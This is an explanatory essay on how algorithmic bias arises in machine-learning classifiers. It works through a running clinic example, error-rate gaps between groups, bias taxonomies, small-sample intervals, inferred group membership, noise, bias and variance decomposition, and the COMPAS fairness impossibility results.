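# Why algorithmic bias arises in ordinary machine learning development

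## Error rates by group and the steps of building a model

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how a computer model treats different groups of people. In machine learning, a model's rule for making predictions is worked out from past examples instead of being written by a programmer. Lenders use such models to estimate who will repay, employers use them to rank applicants, and hospitals use them to estimate who is ill. A model often makes more mistakes about some groups than about others, even though its developers followed standard methods and did not want to discriminate. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, an essay on American employment law, Barocas and Selbst (2016) describe such discrimination as almost always an unintentional product of the algorithm's use rather than a conscious choice by its programmers, and add that this makes its source unusually hard to find.

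### From records to a yes or no

Most of the models at issue are classifiers, which take facts about a person and return a yes or a no. Suppose a clinic wants a classifier to identify which of its patients have a certain illness. Its developers will go through roughly the same steps as anyone else who builds a classifier. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) describes these steps, using a loan-approval system as its example.

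The developers begin by choosing a target, the thing to predict. To predict whether a patient is ill, the clinic has to choose a recorded measure of illness, such as a doctor's diagnosis or a positive laboratory result within a year. Nobody can gather the records of every patient the clinic will ever treat, so the developers work from a sample, very often one that somebody else put together for another purpose. Each person in the sample needs a label, the recorded answer that the model will learn to reproduce. Labels can be wrong, as when a patient is labeled "healthy" because no doctor noticed the illness.

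A model's features are the facts it uses about each person, such as age, blood pressure and past visits. Preparing them involves many small decisions, such as how to fill in missing values, merge detailed categories into broad ones and put measurements on a common scale. Developers also divide up the records. In Suresh and Guttag's example, they use 600 of 1,000 records for training, 100 for validation and 300 for testing.

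In training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs match the labels on the training records as closely as possible, by a measure of total error that the developers chose. In the next step, called model selection, the developers usually compare several versions with different designs or settings and keep the one that does best on the validation records. The model usually outputs a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that the patient is ill, so someone has to set a threshold above which the clinic treats the score as a yes. If a missed illness and a false alarm are equally bad, the best threshold is one half, which gives the fewest mistakes, at least when the scores are the true probabilities. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, derives this result and notes that the best threshold is different when one error is worse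 than the other. Finally, the developers test the model on the records they held back and report how often it is right.

### Two ways of being wrong

"How often it is right" turns out to be a poor summary. A group is a set of people who share a value of a sensitive attribute such as sex, race or age band, and a group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the outcome is truly positive. "Positive" means only the answer that the model looks for, which in the clinic is illness. (In hiring it is usually the welcome answer and in predicting loan default the unwelcome one, a frequent source of confusion.) The false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of true positives that the model calls negative. The false positive rate, or false alarm rate, is the share of true negatives that the model calls positive. If Y is the true outcome, Ŷ the model's answer and G the group, then for a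 group g:

miss rate = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = g)

false alarm rate = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = g)

An error-rate gap is the difference between two groups in one of these rates, and one has to say which.

Suppose the clinic's patients fall into two groups, A and B. The clinic runs its model on all of them and later learns who was ill.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Ill patients | 800 | 200 |
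| Ill patients the model misses | 160 | 80 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 40% |
| Healthy patients | 7,200 | 1,800 |
| Healthy patients the model flags | 720 | 180 |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 89% | 87% |

The base rate and the false alarm rate are both 10% in each group, but the model misses 40% of ill patients in B and 20% in A. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, barely reflects this difference because only one patient in ten is ill, which gives the miss rate a weight of one tenth. For group B, accuracy is 1 − (0.1 × 0.40) − (0.9 × 0.10) = 0.87. If the developers report only the accuracy for the whole clinic, 88.6%, the higher miss rate in B is hidden. A model that called every patient healthy would have a higher accuracy, 90% in each group, but would miss every ill patient. Suresh and Guttag warn against relying on a single aggregate figure or a single type of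 metric, and note that people do so because it makes models easier to compare.

Error rates depend on where the threshold lies, whereas calibration is a property of the scores. A model is calibrated if about 30% of the people it gives a risk of 30% have the outcome, and likewise at every other score. It is calibrated by group if this holds within A and within B separately. Standard training often produces calibration by group without special effort. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida. Its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes.

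However, a model can be calibrated for each group and still have the clinic's problem. If the available features predict illness poorly in group B, the model can give most patients there a score near 10%, which is correct on average, and still score few of the ill patients above the threshold. Calibrated scores also generally produce unequal error rates when base rates differ between groups.

### Where the causes lie

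The table shows a gap but not its cause. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this problem with an invented example of two colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She suspects that the training data had too few examples, so she adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her co-worker has a model that rates job applicants from their résumés, and it rarely rates women as suitable. He also collects many more records of women, but his model does not improve, because its labels are ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and more ratings from the same source carry the same prejudice.

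Researchers have classified such causes in several ways. In 1996, Friedman and Nissenbaum proposed an early scheme that covered computer systems in general. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they distinguished between preexisting bias, which is rooted in social institutions and practices; technical bias, which comes from technical constraints; and emergent bias, which arises in use.

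Barocas and Selbst (2015) go through the steps of data mining, the search for predictive patterns in large datasets, in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, prepared for the American agency that enforces employment discrimination law. They name four places where unintended discrimination can enter: the definition of the problem, the examples from which the computer learns, the level of detail in the features, and proxies, which are useful features that happen to track group membership. They also divide the resulting models into those that are "not good enough" and those that are "too good". Their example of a "too good" model is a tool for predicting which employees will quit. Distance from home to work was among the best predictors, but in segregated cities it also tracks race. The company behind the tool dropped that feature. A "too good" model may have no error-rate gap and still shut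 a group out, so checking error rates alone would not reveal the problem.

Suresh and Guttag's own list is finer and follows the life of a model from data collection to use. They name seven sources of harm:

- Historical bias: the data are accurate and the world they record is unequal. Word embeddings, the strings of numbers that stand for words in language software, tie "nurse" to women and "engineer" to men because the texts behind them do.
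- Representation bias: the sample holds too few people of some kind for the model to do well on them. Perfect sampling does not prevent this. In a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40, pregnant people might make up 5%.
- Measurement bias: a feature or label stands in for something else, and does so less well for one group, as when "diagnosed with the condition" stands in for "has the condition" and doctors underdiagnose that group.
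- Aggregation bias: a single model serves groups for whom the same facts mean different things. A general model of Twitter posts would misread those of gang-involved young people in Chicago, where a line that looks like a threat may be a local rapper's lyric.
- Learning bias: a choice made in training amplifies differences in performance. Developers who compress a model to save space can lose what it had learned about rarer kinds of people.
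- Evaluation bias: the test data do not resemble the people whom the model will serve. Images of dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common face benchmarks, so a product could fail them and still score well.
- Deployment bias: people use the model for something other than its purpose, as when a court takes a score for the risk of reoffending and uses it to decide the length of a sentence.

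Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), replace the list with a sum. Let D be the gap between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group in the scores that some rule assigns. Write f for the ideal rule, g for the rule that aims at the outcome measure the designer chose, h for the best version of g that uses only the chosen inputs, and t for what training delivers. Then

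D(t) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)]

The brackets show how much the choice of outcome, the choice of inputs and the training procedure each add to the gap. D(f) is structural disadvantage, the part that would remain under a perfect rule. The equation holds by construction because the middle terms cancel. It is useful because it requires people to specify which bracket they mean. However, it describes a gap in scores, while the clinic's gap is in errors.

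All these schemes broadly separate causes in the data from choices in development. Historical, representation and measurement bias belong to the data, while aggregation, learning and evaluation bias arise later. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses the term "algorithmic bias" only for the later group. The division is useful because the remedies differ, but it blurs under closer examination. If only one patient in ten at a clinic is ill, that is a fact about the clinic's data, but the developer still chooses whether to leave the training records as they are or discard healthy patients until the classes balance, a form of resampling. Similarly, when a blood test is missing, the developer chooses the number that replaces it. For this reason, Suresh and Guttag object to the common remark that "the data is biased", which treats a dataset as a fixed object, separate from the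 human decisions that produced it.

Experiments also provide evidence that the data is not the only source of these gaps. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports tests on data with equal numbers from each group and no correlation between group and label. Performance still differed by group, and the size of the gap varied between models. In a comparison by income, a model trained on all groups together had a wider gap than models trained on each group separately, to the disadvantage of the poorest quarter. Part of such a gap may still come from the data, since groups of equal size are not necessarily equally easy to predict, but differences between models trained on the same data must come from the models.

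A more workable test is to count a step as a cause if changing it, with everything else fixed, would change the gap. Often more than one step meets this test. In the clinic, adding more records of ill patients from B might cut the misses there from 80 to 40. Lowering the threshold for B might do the same, but with more false alarms. If one change worked, that would not prove that the other step played no part in the gap.

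### Whether a gap is an injustice

Unequal error rates are one of several things people mean by bias. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, sorted 6,520 articles by topic and found widely different meanings. In some articles, bias is a statistical setting to tune rather than a fault. Statistical bias, the error that arises when a model class cannot fit the true pattern, is a separate idea. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023), in *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, use the older sense of systematic error, under which a real and well-measured difference between populations is not bias, even if it is unfair. Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, uses a broader definition that includes unjust, inaccurate or otherwise disparate outcomes.

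Even the purely statistical measures give conflicting results. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reduce the dozens of proposed fairness criteria to three families, which require equality across groups in the rate of positive answers, the error rates, or the frequency of the outcome among people with the same score. The clinic's model flags 17% of patients in A and 15% in B, which looks nearly even. But 47% of the flagged patients in A are ill, compared with 40% in B. Among the patients it clears, 2.4% in A and 4.7% in B are ill.

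The best-known dispute over whether a gap in error rates is unfair concerns COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not rearrested, 44.9% of black defendants had a score that ProPublica counted as high risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who were rearrested, 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had a score that it did not count as high risk. The makers of COMPAS replied that a given score meant the same chance of rearrest for both groups.

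Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false alarm rates are not unfair in themselves. Long holds that a fair procedure gives proper weight to the interests of everyone who risks a wrong decision by setting the right thresholds, and that equal false alarm rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Long does not conclude that the use of COMPAS is fair, only that a complaint against it should rest on something other than unequal false alarm rates. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, considers the ratio of false positives to false negatives, and argues that a difference between groups in this ratio does not constitute unfairness but is an important reason to suspect it. In the clinic, the ratio is 4.5 in A and 2.25 in B.

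Long's argument is strongest where base rates differ, because a gap in error rates can then appear even when every score means the same thing for both groups. The clinic's base rates are equal, so its gap must have another source, and Hellman's more modest claim is reason enough to look for it. Error rates can't show how much the gap matters to patients. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of algorithms are at best loosely connected to what happens to people. Whether the 80 patients the model missed in group B are harmed depends a good deal on whether the clinic sees them again next month or discharges them without follow-up.

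## Measuring the gap and splitting it into noise, bias and variance

The choice of which error rate to measure should depend on how each error affects people. In the clinic, a missed illness may go untreated, while a false alarm usually leads only to a second test, so the miss rate is the one to compare. When a bank predicts default, a false alarm means refusing somebody who would have repaid, so the false alarm rate matters more to applicants. This choice is best made before seeing any results. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that an auditor can hide a real problem by reporting only the most favourable measure.

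### Putting an interval on the gap

Group B's miss rate of 40% rests on only 200 ill patients. If p is the observed rate and n the number of truly positive people, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

For group B, this gives about 7 points either way, so the true rate plausibly lies between 33% and 47%. Developers usually have only the test split, the records set aside for testing. If that split holds a fifth of the patients, it contains only 40 ill patients from B, and the interval widens to about 15 points either way.

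The interval for the gap combines the uncertainty of both groups:

(p_B − p_A) ± 1.96 √(p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B + p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A)

The gap is 20 points, give or take 7, across all the clinic's patients. In the test split it is also 20 points, but give or take 16, so the true gap could be anywhere from 4 to 36 points. Most of this uncertainty comes from B, so testing more patients from A would hardly reduce it.

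### Small groups and the largest gap

A model can do well on average for women and for older people, and still miss many illnesses in older women. Developers therefore need to check intersections of groups too, but the number of people in each one shrinks quickly. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) gives an example from Adult, a widely used set of US census records for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. A training set of 4,522 people splits into 228 intersectional groups averaging 20 people each, of whom only 5 have the positive label.

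The formula above fails for a group this small. If the model misses none of five ill patients, p is 0 and the interval has no width, as if the true rate were certain. Ferrara and colleagues use the formula only when there are at least 30 people in each of four cells: positive and negative answers, inside the group and outside it. For smaller groups they use a Bayesian interval. They treat all possible rates as equally likely, update on the observed counts, draw many random values of the gap from the updated distribution and keep the middle 95%. For five patients and no misses, the same approach gives a 95% interval of 0.4% to 46% for the miss rate.

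Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. Ferrara and colleagues show this for rejection rates. If a model rejects 30% of people overall, it has to reject at least six members of a group of ten for the difference to be statistically significant. If it rejects 90% overall, the difference can't be significant in a group of fewer than 35, even if the model rejects every member.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes counting only the part of a gap that sampling error can't explain, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. For the clinic, this is about 13 points with all patients and 4 with the test split. A score of zero doesn't show that the groups fare equally, because a real gap can fall within the sampling error when a group is small. A developer who acts only on this score will leave such a gap unaddressed.

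Comparing many small groups also produces apparent gaps where none exist. Suppose that the clinic divides its patients into 20 groups with 40 ill patients each, and that the true miss rate is 25% in every group. Each observed rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the highest and lowest will typically lie about 25 points apart. Significance tests alone don't solve this, since a developer who tests 228 groups at the 5% level can expect about 11 false positives unless they correct for the number of tests.

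Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six common summaries of how much a model's performance varies between groups, including the difference between the best and worst group. All six overstated the true variation in simulations. When 5,000 people were divided equally among the groups, the overstatement grew with the number of groups, so a model could appear to treat people less equally by language than by age just because there are more languages than age groups. For the variance between groups, the excess equals the average squared standard error of the groups' rates, and subtracting that average removes it.

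Confidence intervals need a further correction. The bootstrap, a common way to compute them, draws new samples from the observed records, with replacement, and recalculates the figure each time. This resampling adds a second round of sampling error to the one already in the observed records. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with equal true performance and found that the 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even after one round of error was subtracted. When both rounds were subtracted, over 99% of the intervals contained the true variance, as did 93–95% in simulations where performance truly differed. On Adult, the uncorrected intervals showed clear differences by race and by age in the true positive rate, which is one minus the miss rate, but the corrected intervals included zero. Leaving out small groups would also avoid the inflation, but it would exclude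 their members from the audit.

### When the developer has to guess who is in which group

Often the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, give several reasons, among them privacy law, rules that stop lenders from collecting applicants' race, and people's own reluctance to say. American auditors commonly infer race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It combines how common each race is among people with a given surname with the share of each racial group that lives in a given area:

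P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

A newer version adds the first name.

Suppose the clinic's developers infer group membership and wrongly label a fifth of B's patients as A and a twentieth of A's as B. The groups stay the same size because 400 patients move each way. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the model's errors, the ill patients labelled B include 160 from B, of whom the model misses 64, and 40 from A, of whom it misses 8. The miss rate is then 72 out of 200, or 36%, for patients labelled B and 21% for those labelled A. The measured gap shrinks from 20 points to 15 because each labelled group mixes patients from both.

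In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) derive the same mixing for audits that compare average prices. They tested it on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where the electoral register includes self-reported race. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for their postal area, age and gender. Of the voters whom the method labelled Black, 74% were Black. The paper's figures also imply that the method labelled 65% of Black voters as Black and 32% as White.

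By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were on average $2.66 a month higher than White voters' premiums. Mixing alone would have reduced this difference to $1.71, but the audit with inferred race gave $3.42. For Hispanic voters, the difference fell slightly, from $3.55 to $3.32. The difference grew for Black voters because the labelling mistakes were not random. The method tends to assign people to the group that dominates their area, so it is likely to count a Black voter in a mostly White area as White. If premiums there are low, the voters still labelled Black pay more on average than Black voters as a whole.

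The test measured premiums rather than error rates, and the premiums depended on postal area by design, so this was a severe test for a method that infers race partly from area. Still, a gap in misses can grow for the same reason. If the clinic's model misses only 4 of the 40 ill B patients labelled A, instead of 16, the measured gap is 22.5 points, more than the true 20.

Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, give a formula for how far off such an estimate will be. In their method, a patient with a 70% chance of belonging to B counts as 0.7 of a member, though the formula also covers yes-or-no labels. Let m be the miss rate among all patients, m_B the estimated miss rate in B, and q the true share of ill patients who belong to B. Let e₁ be the average amount by which the inferred membership exceeds the true one (1 for members, 0 for others) among ill patients whom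 the model missed, and e₂ the same average among those it caught. In a large sample,

error in m_B = [(1 − m_B) · m · e₁ − m_B · (1 − m) · e₂] / q

In the first example, m is 0.24, m_B is 0.36, q is 0.2, e₁ is −0.033 and e₂ is 0.011. The error is −4 points, the difference between the measured 36% and the true 40%. An auditor who doesn't know patients' true groups can't calculate e₁ and e₂. Wastvedt and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible values for both and reporting the resulting range of miss rates. If even some patients state their own group, the auditor can narrow that range considerably.

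An auditor can also avoid guessing about individuals. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) combines a company's records with a census table that shares one variable with them, such as occupation, and finds the range of gaps that fit both sources. The true gap lay within this range in all 25,000 simulated cases. However, the cases had only three yes-or-no variables, and the gaps were in the rate of positive answers. For a gap in miss rates, the auditor would also need to know how the true outcome varies with group membership, and a census is unlikely to record that for an illness.

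### Noise, statistical bias and variance

Once a gap is too large to be chance, developers can look at what kind of error produces it. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split each group's error rate into noise, bias and variance. They imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new sample of the same size from the same population. Each person then has a best answer, the one most likely to be right given the recorded features, and a main answer, the majority vote of all the models.

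Noise is the chance that even the best answer is wrong, because people with identical features can have different outcomes. Statistical bias is 1 if the main answer differs from the best answer and 0 if it doesn't. Variance is the share of models that disagree with the main answer. Averaging over the people in each group gives

error rate in group a = N_a + B_a + V_a

gap = |(N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B)|

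where N stands for noise, B for statistical bias and V for variance (as a subscript, B is still the group). This holds for total error, the miss rate and the false alarm rate. The three differences can have opposite signs, so a small gap may consist of two large ones that nearly cancel.

With yes-or-no answers, where each mistake counts as one (zero-one loss), variance in the formula can lower the error as well as raise it. If the best answer for a patient is "ill" but 70% of the models answer "healthy", the main answer is wrong, so statistical bias is 1. The 30% of models that disagree with the majority are right, so their variance counts as −0.3, which leaves an error of 0.7. If the majority had been right, the models that disagreed would have been wrong, and the variance would have counted as positive. More data generally makes models agree more, so it can increase the errors on patients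 whom the majority gets wrong.

Noise also has a weight, 2r − 1, where r is the share of models that give the best answer. If the patient's features imply an 80% chance of illness, the noise is 0.2 and its weight is 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4. The expected error is 1 − 0.3 − 0.08 = 0.62. Direct calculation also gives 0.62, because 70% of the models are wrong with probability 0.8 and 30% with probability 0.2. When models predict a quantity and are scored by squared error, both weights are always 1.

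The remedy depends on which term dominates:

- If noise differs, the recorded features predict the outcome less well in one group. More patients of the same kind won't help, and the developers need to measure something new, such as a blood test that detects the illness in B.
- If statistical bias differs, the model class fits one group's pattern worse than the other's, as a straight line may fit one half of a curve and not the rest. Here the developers should try a different or more flexible class.
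- If variance differs, one group may have too few training records, or its members may differ more among themselves, and a flexible model picks up accidents of the sample. Collecting more people from that group should help.

Chen and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that if noise differs between two groups, no model can have an expected gap of zero unless it uses additional information or has more statistical bias or variance than the best possible classifier. The best possible classifier has no statistical bias or variance, so its gap equals the difference in noise, and only differences in statistical bias or variance can cancel that.

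In practice, closing such a gap with the same features means giving some people an answer other than the best one. Chen and colleagues think this is justified only if the model is already close to the best possible and nobody can measure additional useful features. But they define "best" by counting a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. A clinic that considers a missed illness worse could reasonably lower its threshold for B, even though the decomposition would count this as added statistical bias.

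Variance is the easiest of the three terms to estimate. Developers can train a model on many resampled versions of their training records and count how often the models disagree for each group. Noise and statistical bias are harder to estimate because they are defined relative to the best possible classifier, which nobody has.

### Fitting a learning curve for each group

A learning curve, which shows how the error rate falls as the training set grows, gives an indirect way to separate the terms. Chen and colleagues assume that each group's error rate eventually follows

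error(n) = α n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of training records from that group. The first part shrinks with more data and is largely variance. The constant δ is what would be left with unlimited data, namely noise and any statistical bias that persists.

To fit the curves, the developers hold back at least a fifth of the records for testing and train models on random subsets of the rest, with sizes such as 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000. At each size, they choose the model's settings again and record each group's miss rate. They repeat this with new random splits (Chen and colleagues used 50), average the results and find the values of α, β and δ that fit each group best.

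Suppose the clinic's curves give miss rates of 0.17 + 2.7/√n for A and 0.25 + 6.7/√n for B, where n is the number of training records from that group. With 8,000 records from A and 2,000 from B, the miss rates are 20% and 40%. With 8,000 from each, B's miss rate would fall to 32.5% and the gap to 12.5 percentage points. With unlimited data from both, the gap would still be 8 points, and the clinic would need new features or another kind of model to reduce it further.

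Such forecasts are fragile because, at realistic sample sizes, the part of the error that shrinks with more data often dominates, so quite different values of δ can fit the same points. Chen and colleagues illustrated this with artificial data whose noise they knew, and had difficulty recovering that noise from the curves. Two curves can also cross, even twice, so a gap may disappear as the data grow and then return.

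### Results on income, book reviews and intensive care

Chen and colleagues tried the approach on the Adult dataset with a random forest that did not use sex as a feature. The model missed 38.8% of high-earning men and 44.8% of high-earning women, but its false alarm rate was higher for men, at 11.1% against 3.3%. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap in miss rates fell by 40%. Extending the fitted curves to unlimited data left gaps of about 4 percentage points in misses and 8 in false alarms. The false alarm gap was already about 8 points, so more records of the same kind would apparently do little to reduce it.

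The gap in misses is uncertain. The miss rates had intervals of ±2.6 points for men and ±6.4 points for women, which makes the gap 6 points, give or take 7. The downward trend, which Chen and colleagues averaged over 50 runs, is firmer evidence than the gap in any one test. Their estimates of noise varied widely by method. One method gave 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women, while another gave 0.1–4.0% for men and 0.1–2.7% for women.

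They also looked for subgroups where new features might help. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, compared with 54% and 46% in all other occupations. They suggest that the recorded features may explain pay better for male managers than for female managers, and that splitting this occupation into finer categories could help.

In a second dataset, of 13,244 book reviews, only 18% were of books by women, and a model predicted the ratings in those reviews less accurately than the ratings of books by men. Adding reviews of both men's and women's books reduced the errors for both but left the gap in place. When Chen and colleagues kept the number of reviews of men's books fixed and added only reviews of women's books, the errors for women's books fell below those for men's. The gap seems to have come mainly from a shortage of reviews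 of women's books.

The third test used notes on 25,879 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital to predict which patients would die there. Among patients whose notes concerned cancer, the total error rate ranged from 0.12 for Hispanic patients to 0.30 for those recorded as "Other". The learning curves suggested that more notes would not reduce these errors, so Chen and colleagues recommended adding features such as laboratory results.

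These figures may partly reflect chance. The cancer patients were one of 50 topics and stood out because their error rates varied so much between groups. Among that many topics, some can show large gaps by chance. The hospital had only 832 Hispanic patients, and fewer with cancer. Repeating the random split 50 times averages out chance variation from the split, but not from which patients the hospital admitted. For the miss rate over all patients, the intervals of the ethnic groups overlapped, except for Asian patients.

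All this is early evidence, and no later study seems to have retested the full decomposition on new data. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), a later paper on variance in fair classification, notes that researchers often can't estimate noise or statistical bias directly because they don't have the best possible classifier. The decomposition also doesn't identify which development step caused the gap, since a gap in variance may come from the sampling or from an overly flexible model.

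### Labels taken as true

All three terms measure error against the recorded labels, and Chen and colleagues explicitly leave historical bias in the labels out of their analysis. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) examines how wrong labels distort comparisons between groups. If doctors underdiagnose group B and the model misses the same patients, the audit counts those misses as correct answers, so the measured miss rate in B is too low. The learning curve may still look excellent because it measures only agreement with the doctors' records.

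## Choosing what to predict when the record reflects past inequality

Testing a model against the recorded labels can't show whether its developers chose the right thing to predict. Two problems can make the choice a bad one, and people often call both "biased data". The first is historical bias, in which the record is accurate but the world it describes is unequal. A bank's files may correctly show that members of group B default on loans more often, because employers have long paid them less and they have smaller savings. The second is a proxy outcome, a measurable quantity that developers predict in place of the one that matters, such as the cost of a patient's care in place of the patient's need for it. A proxy widens gaps between groups when it differs from the intended quantity more in one group than in another.

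A perfect record of the quantity that matters would fix a bad proxy but not historical bias, which distinguishes the two problems. The bank's files were already correct, so better records would not remove its historical bias.

Whether a system's problem is historical bias or a poor proxy can depend on its purpose. Austria's public employment service scored job seekers on their employment prospects. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, it gave systematically lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support. If employers hire these people less often, the scores may have been accurate, and the problem is historical bias. But if the service wanted to find who would gain most from support, employment prospects were only a proxy, and possibly a poor one.

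### How unequal base rates become unequal error rates

Suppose the bank's model gives every applicant a default risk of either 0.2 or 0.6, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.5. The scores are calibrated in both groups, so 20% of the people at 0.2 would default and 60% of the people at 0.6 would. The lower score goes to 80% of applicants in group A and 50% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
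| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Score 0.2 (of whom would default) | 800 (160) | 500 (100) |
| Score 0.6 (of whom would default) | 200 (120) | 500 (300) |
| Base rate | 28% | 40% |
| False alarm rate | 80 of 720, or 11% | 200 of 600, or 33% |
| Miss rate | 160 of 280, or 57% | 100 of 400, or 25% |

An applicant who would have repaid is three times as likely to be refused in B as in A, even though a score means the same thing in both groups and the bank applies the same threshold to everyone. The gap arises because 40% of people who score 0.6 would have repaid, and B has many more people with that score. For the same reason, the model catches more of B's defaulters.

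This also holds when there are more than two scores. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports a simulation of 20,000 people in two equal groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. The scores were constructed to be calibrated. At every threshold applied to both groups, the group with the higher base rate had the higher false alarm rate and the lower miss rate.

### COMPAS and the impossibility results

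The dispute over COMPAS arose from this arithmetic. ProPublica had found a higher false alarm rate for Black defendants than for White defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups, because similar shares of the Black and White defendants who received one were later arrested again.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true, and that the second made the first unavoidable. Write p for a group's base rate and PPV for the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are truly positive. A group of N people contains pN true positives, and the model flags pN(1 − miss rate) of them. For each one, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV true negatives on average. Dividing by the number of true negatives, (1 − p)N, gives

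false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − miss rate)

The equation holds for any classifier. If two groups have the same PPV and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false alarm rates must differ, unless the model raises no false alarms. In the bank's case, PPV is 60% in both groups, and the equation gives the false alarm rates in the table, 11% and 33%.

Chouldechova applied it to ProPublica's data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants in Broward County. The recorded rate of reoffending within two years was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. ProPublica had counted every COMPAS score above 4, on a scale of 1 to 10, as high risk. Some critics thought this cutoff was too low and suggested 7, but large gaps remained at that cutoff too. Chouldechova also calculated that closing the gap in false alarms while keeping PPV equal would require the miss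 rate for Black defendants to rise from the 28% ProPublica had found to around 70%.

Differences in criminal history account for only part of the gap. Among defendants with no recorded reoffending, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. After adjustment for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

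Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone sets a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- True positives have the same average score in each group.
- True negatives have the same average score in each group.

Their theorem states that all three can hold only if the two groups have equal base rates or the available facts allow perfect prediction. A short derivation shows why. Let x be the average score of true positives and y the average score of true negatives, and suppose that each is the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

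p·x + (1 − p)·y = p, and therefore p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must also be the same. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0. In the bank's example, the applicants who would repay have an average score of 0.24 in A and 0.33 in B.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also prove that a score can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The theorems hold for any method of scoring, so they apply to a judge's estimates as much as to a computer's.

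Later work has ruled out some apparent ways around the conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) considers every finite checklist of fairness criteria, not just particular combinations, and recovers the earlier results as the checklist grows. It also shows a limit to removing group information from the features. Suppose developers transform the features until they have the same distribution in both groups overall, among people who have the outcome, and among people who don't. If base rates differ between the groups, the transformed features can't predict the outcome at all.

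### Why such a gap need not show a faulty model

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that differences in error rates are poor evidence of a bad or discriminatory model. In their view, a court should detain defendants whose risk exceeds the ratio of the harm of detention to the benefit of preventing a crime. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as a detention does harm, the threshold is 50%. A court that applies this threshold to everyone holds everyone to the same standard.

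Whether a court holds two groups to the same standard depends on how it treats people close to the threshold. But error rates average over everybody on one side of the threshold, including people far from it, so they depend heavily on how risk is spread within each group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Two groups will generally have different spreads of risk, and so different error rates, even if the model estimates every individual's risk correctly.

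Corbett-Davies and Goel tested this on the Broward County data with their own model of arrest for a violent offence. The recorded rates of such arrests were 21% for Black defendants and 12% for White defendants. To check whether the model had less useful information about Black defendants, they compared its AUC for the two groups. The AUC here is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defendant who was arrested for a violent offence above a randomly chosen one who was not. It was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for White defendants, so the model ranked both groups about equally well.

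They then made the model worse on purpose. They pooled low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and gave everyone in a pool its average risk. This lowered the false alarm rate for Black defendants, which reached the White rate once the AUC had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. An auditor who looked only at false alarm rates would have recorded this as an improvement, although the court would now be detaining Black defendants almost at random. (Separate thresholds for the two groups would also close the gap, but people with the same risk would then get different decisions.)

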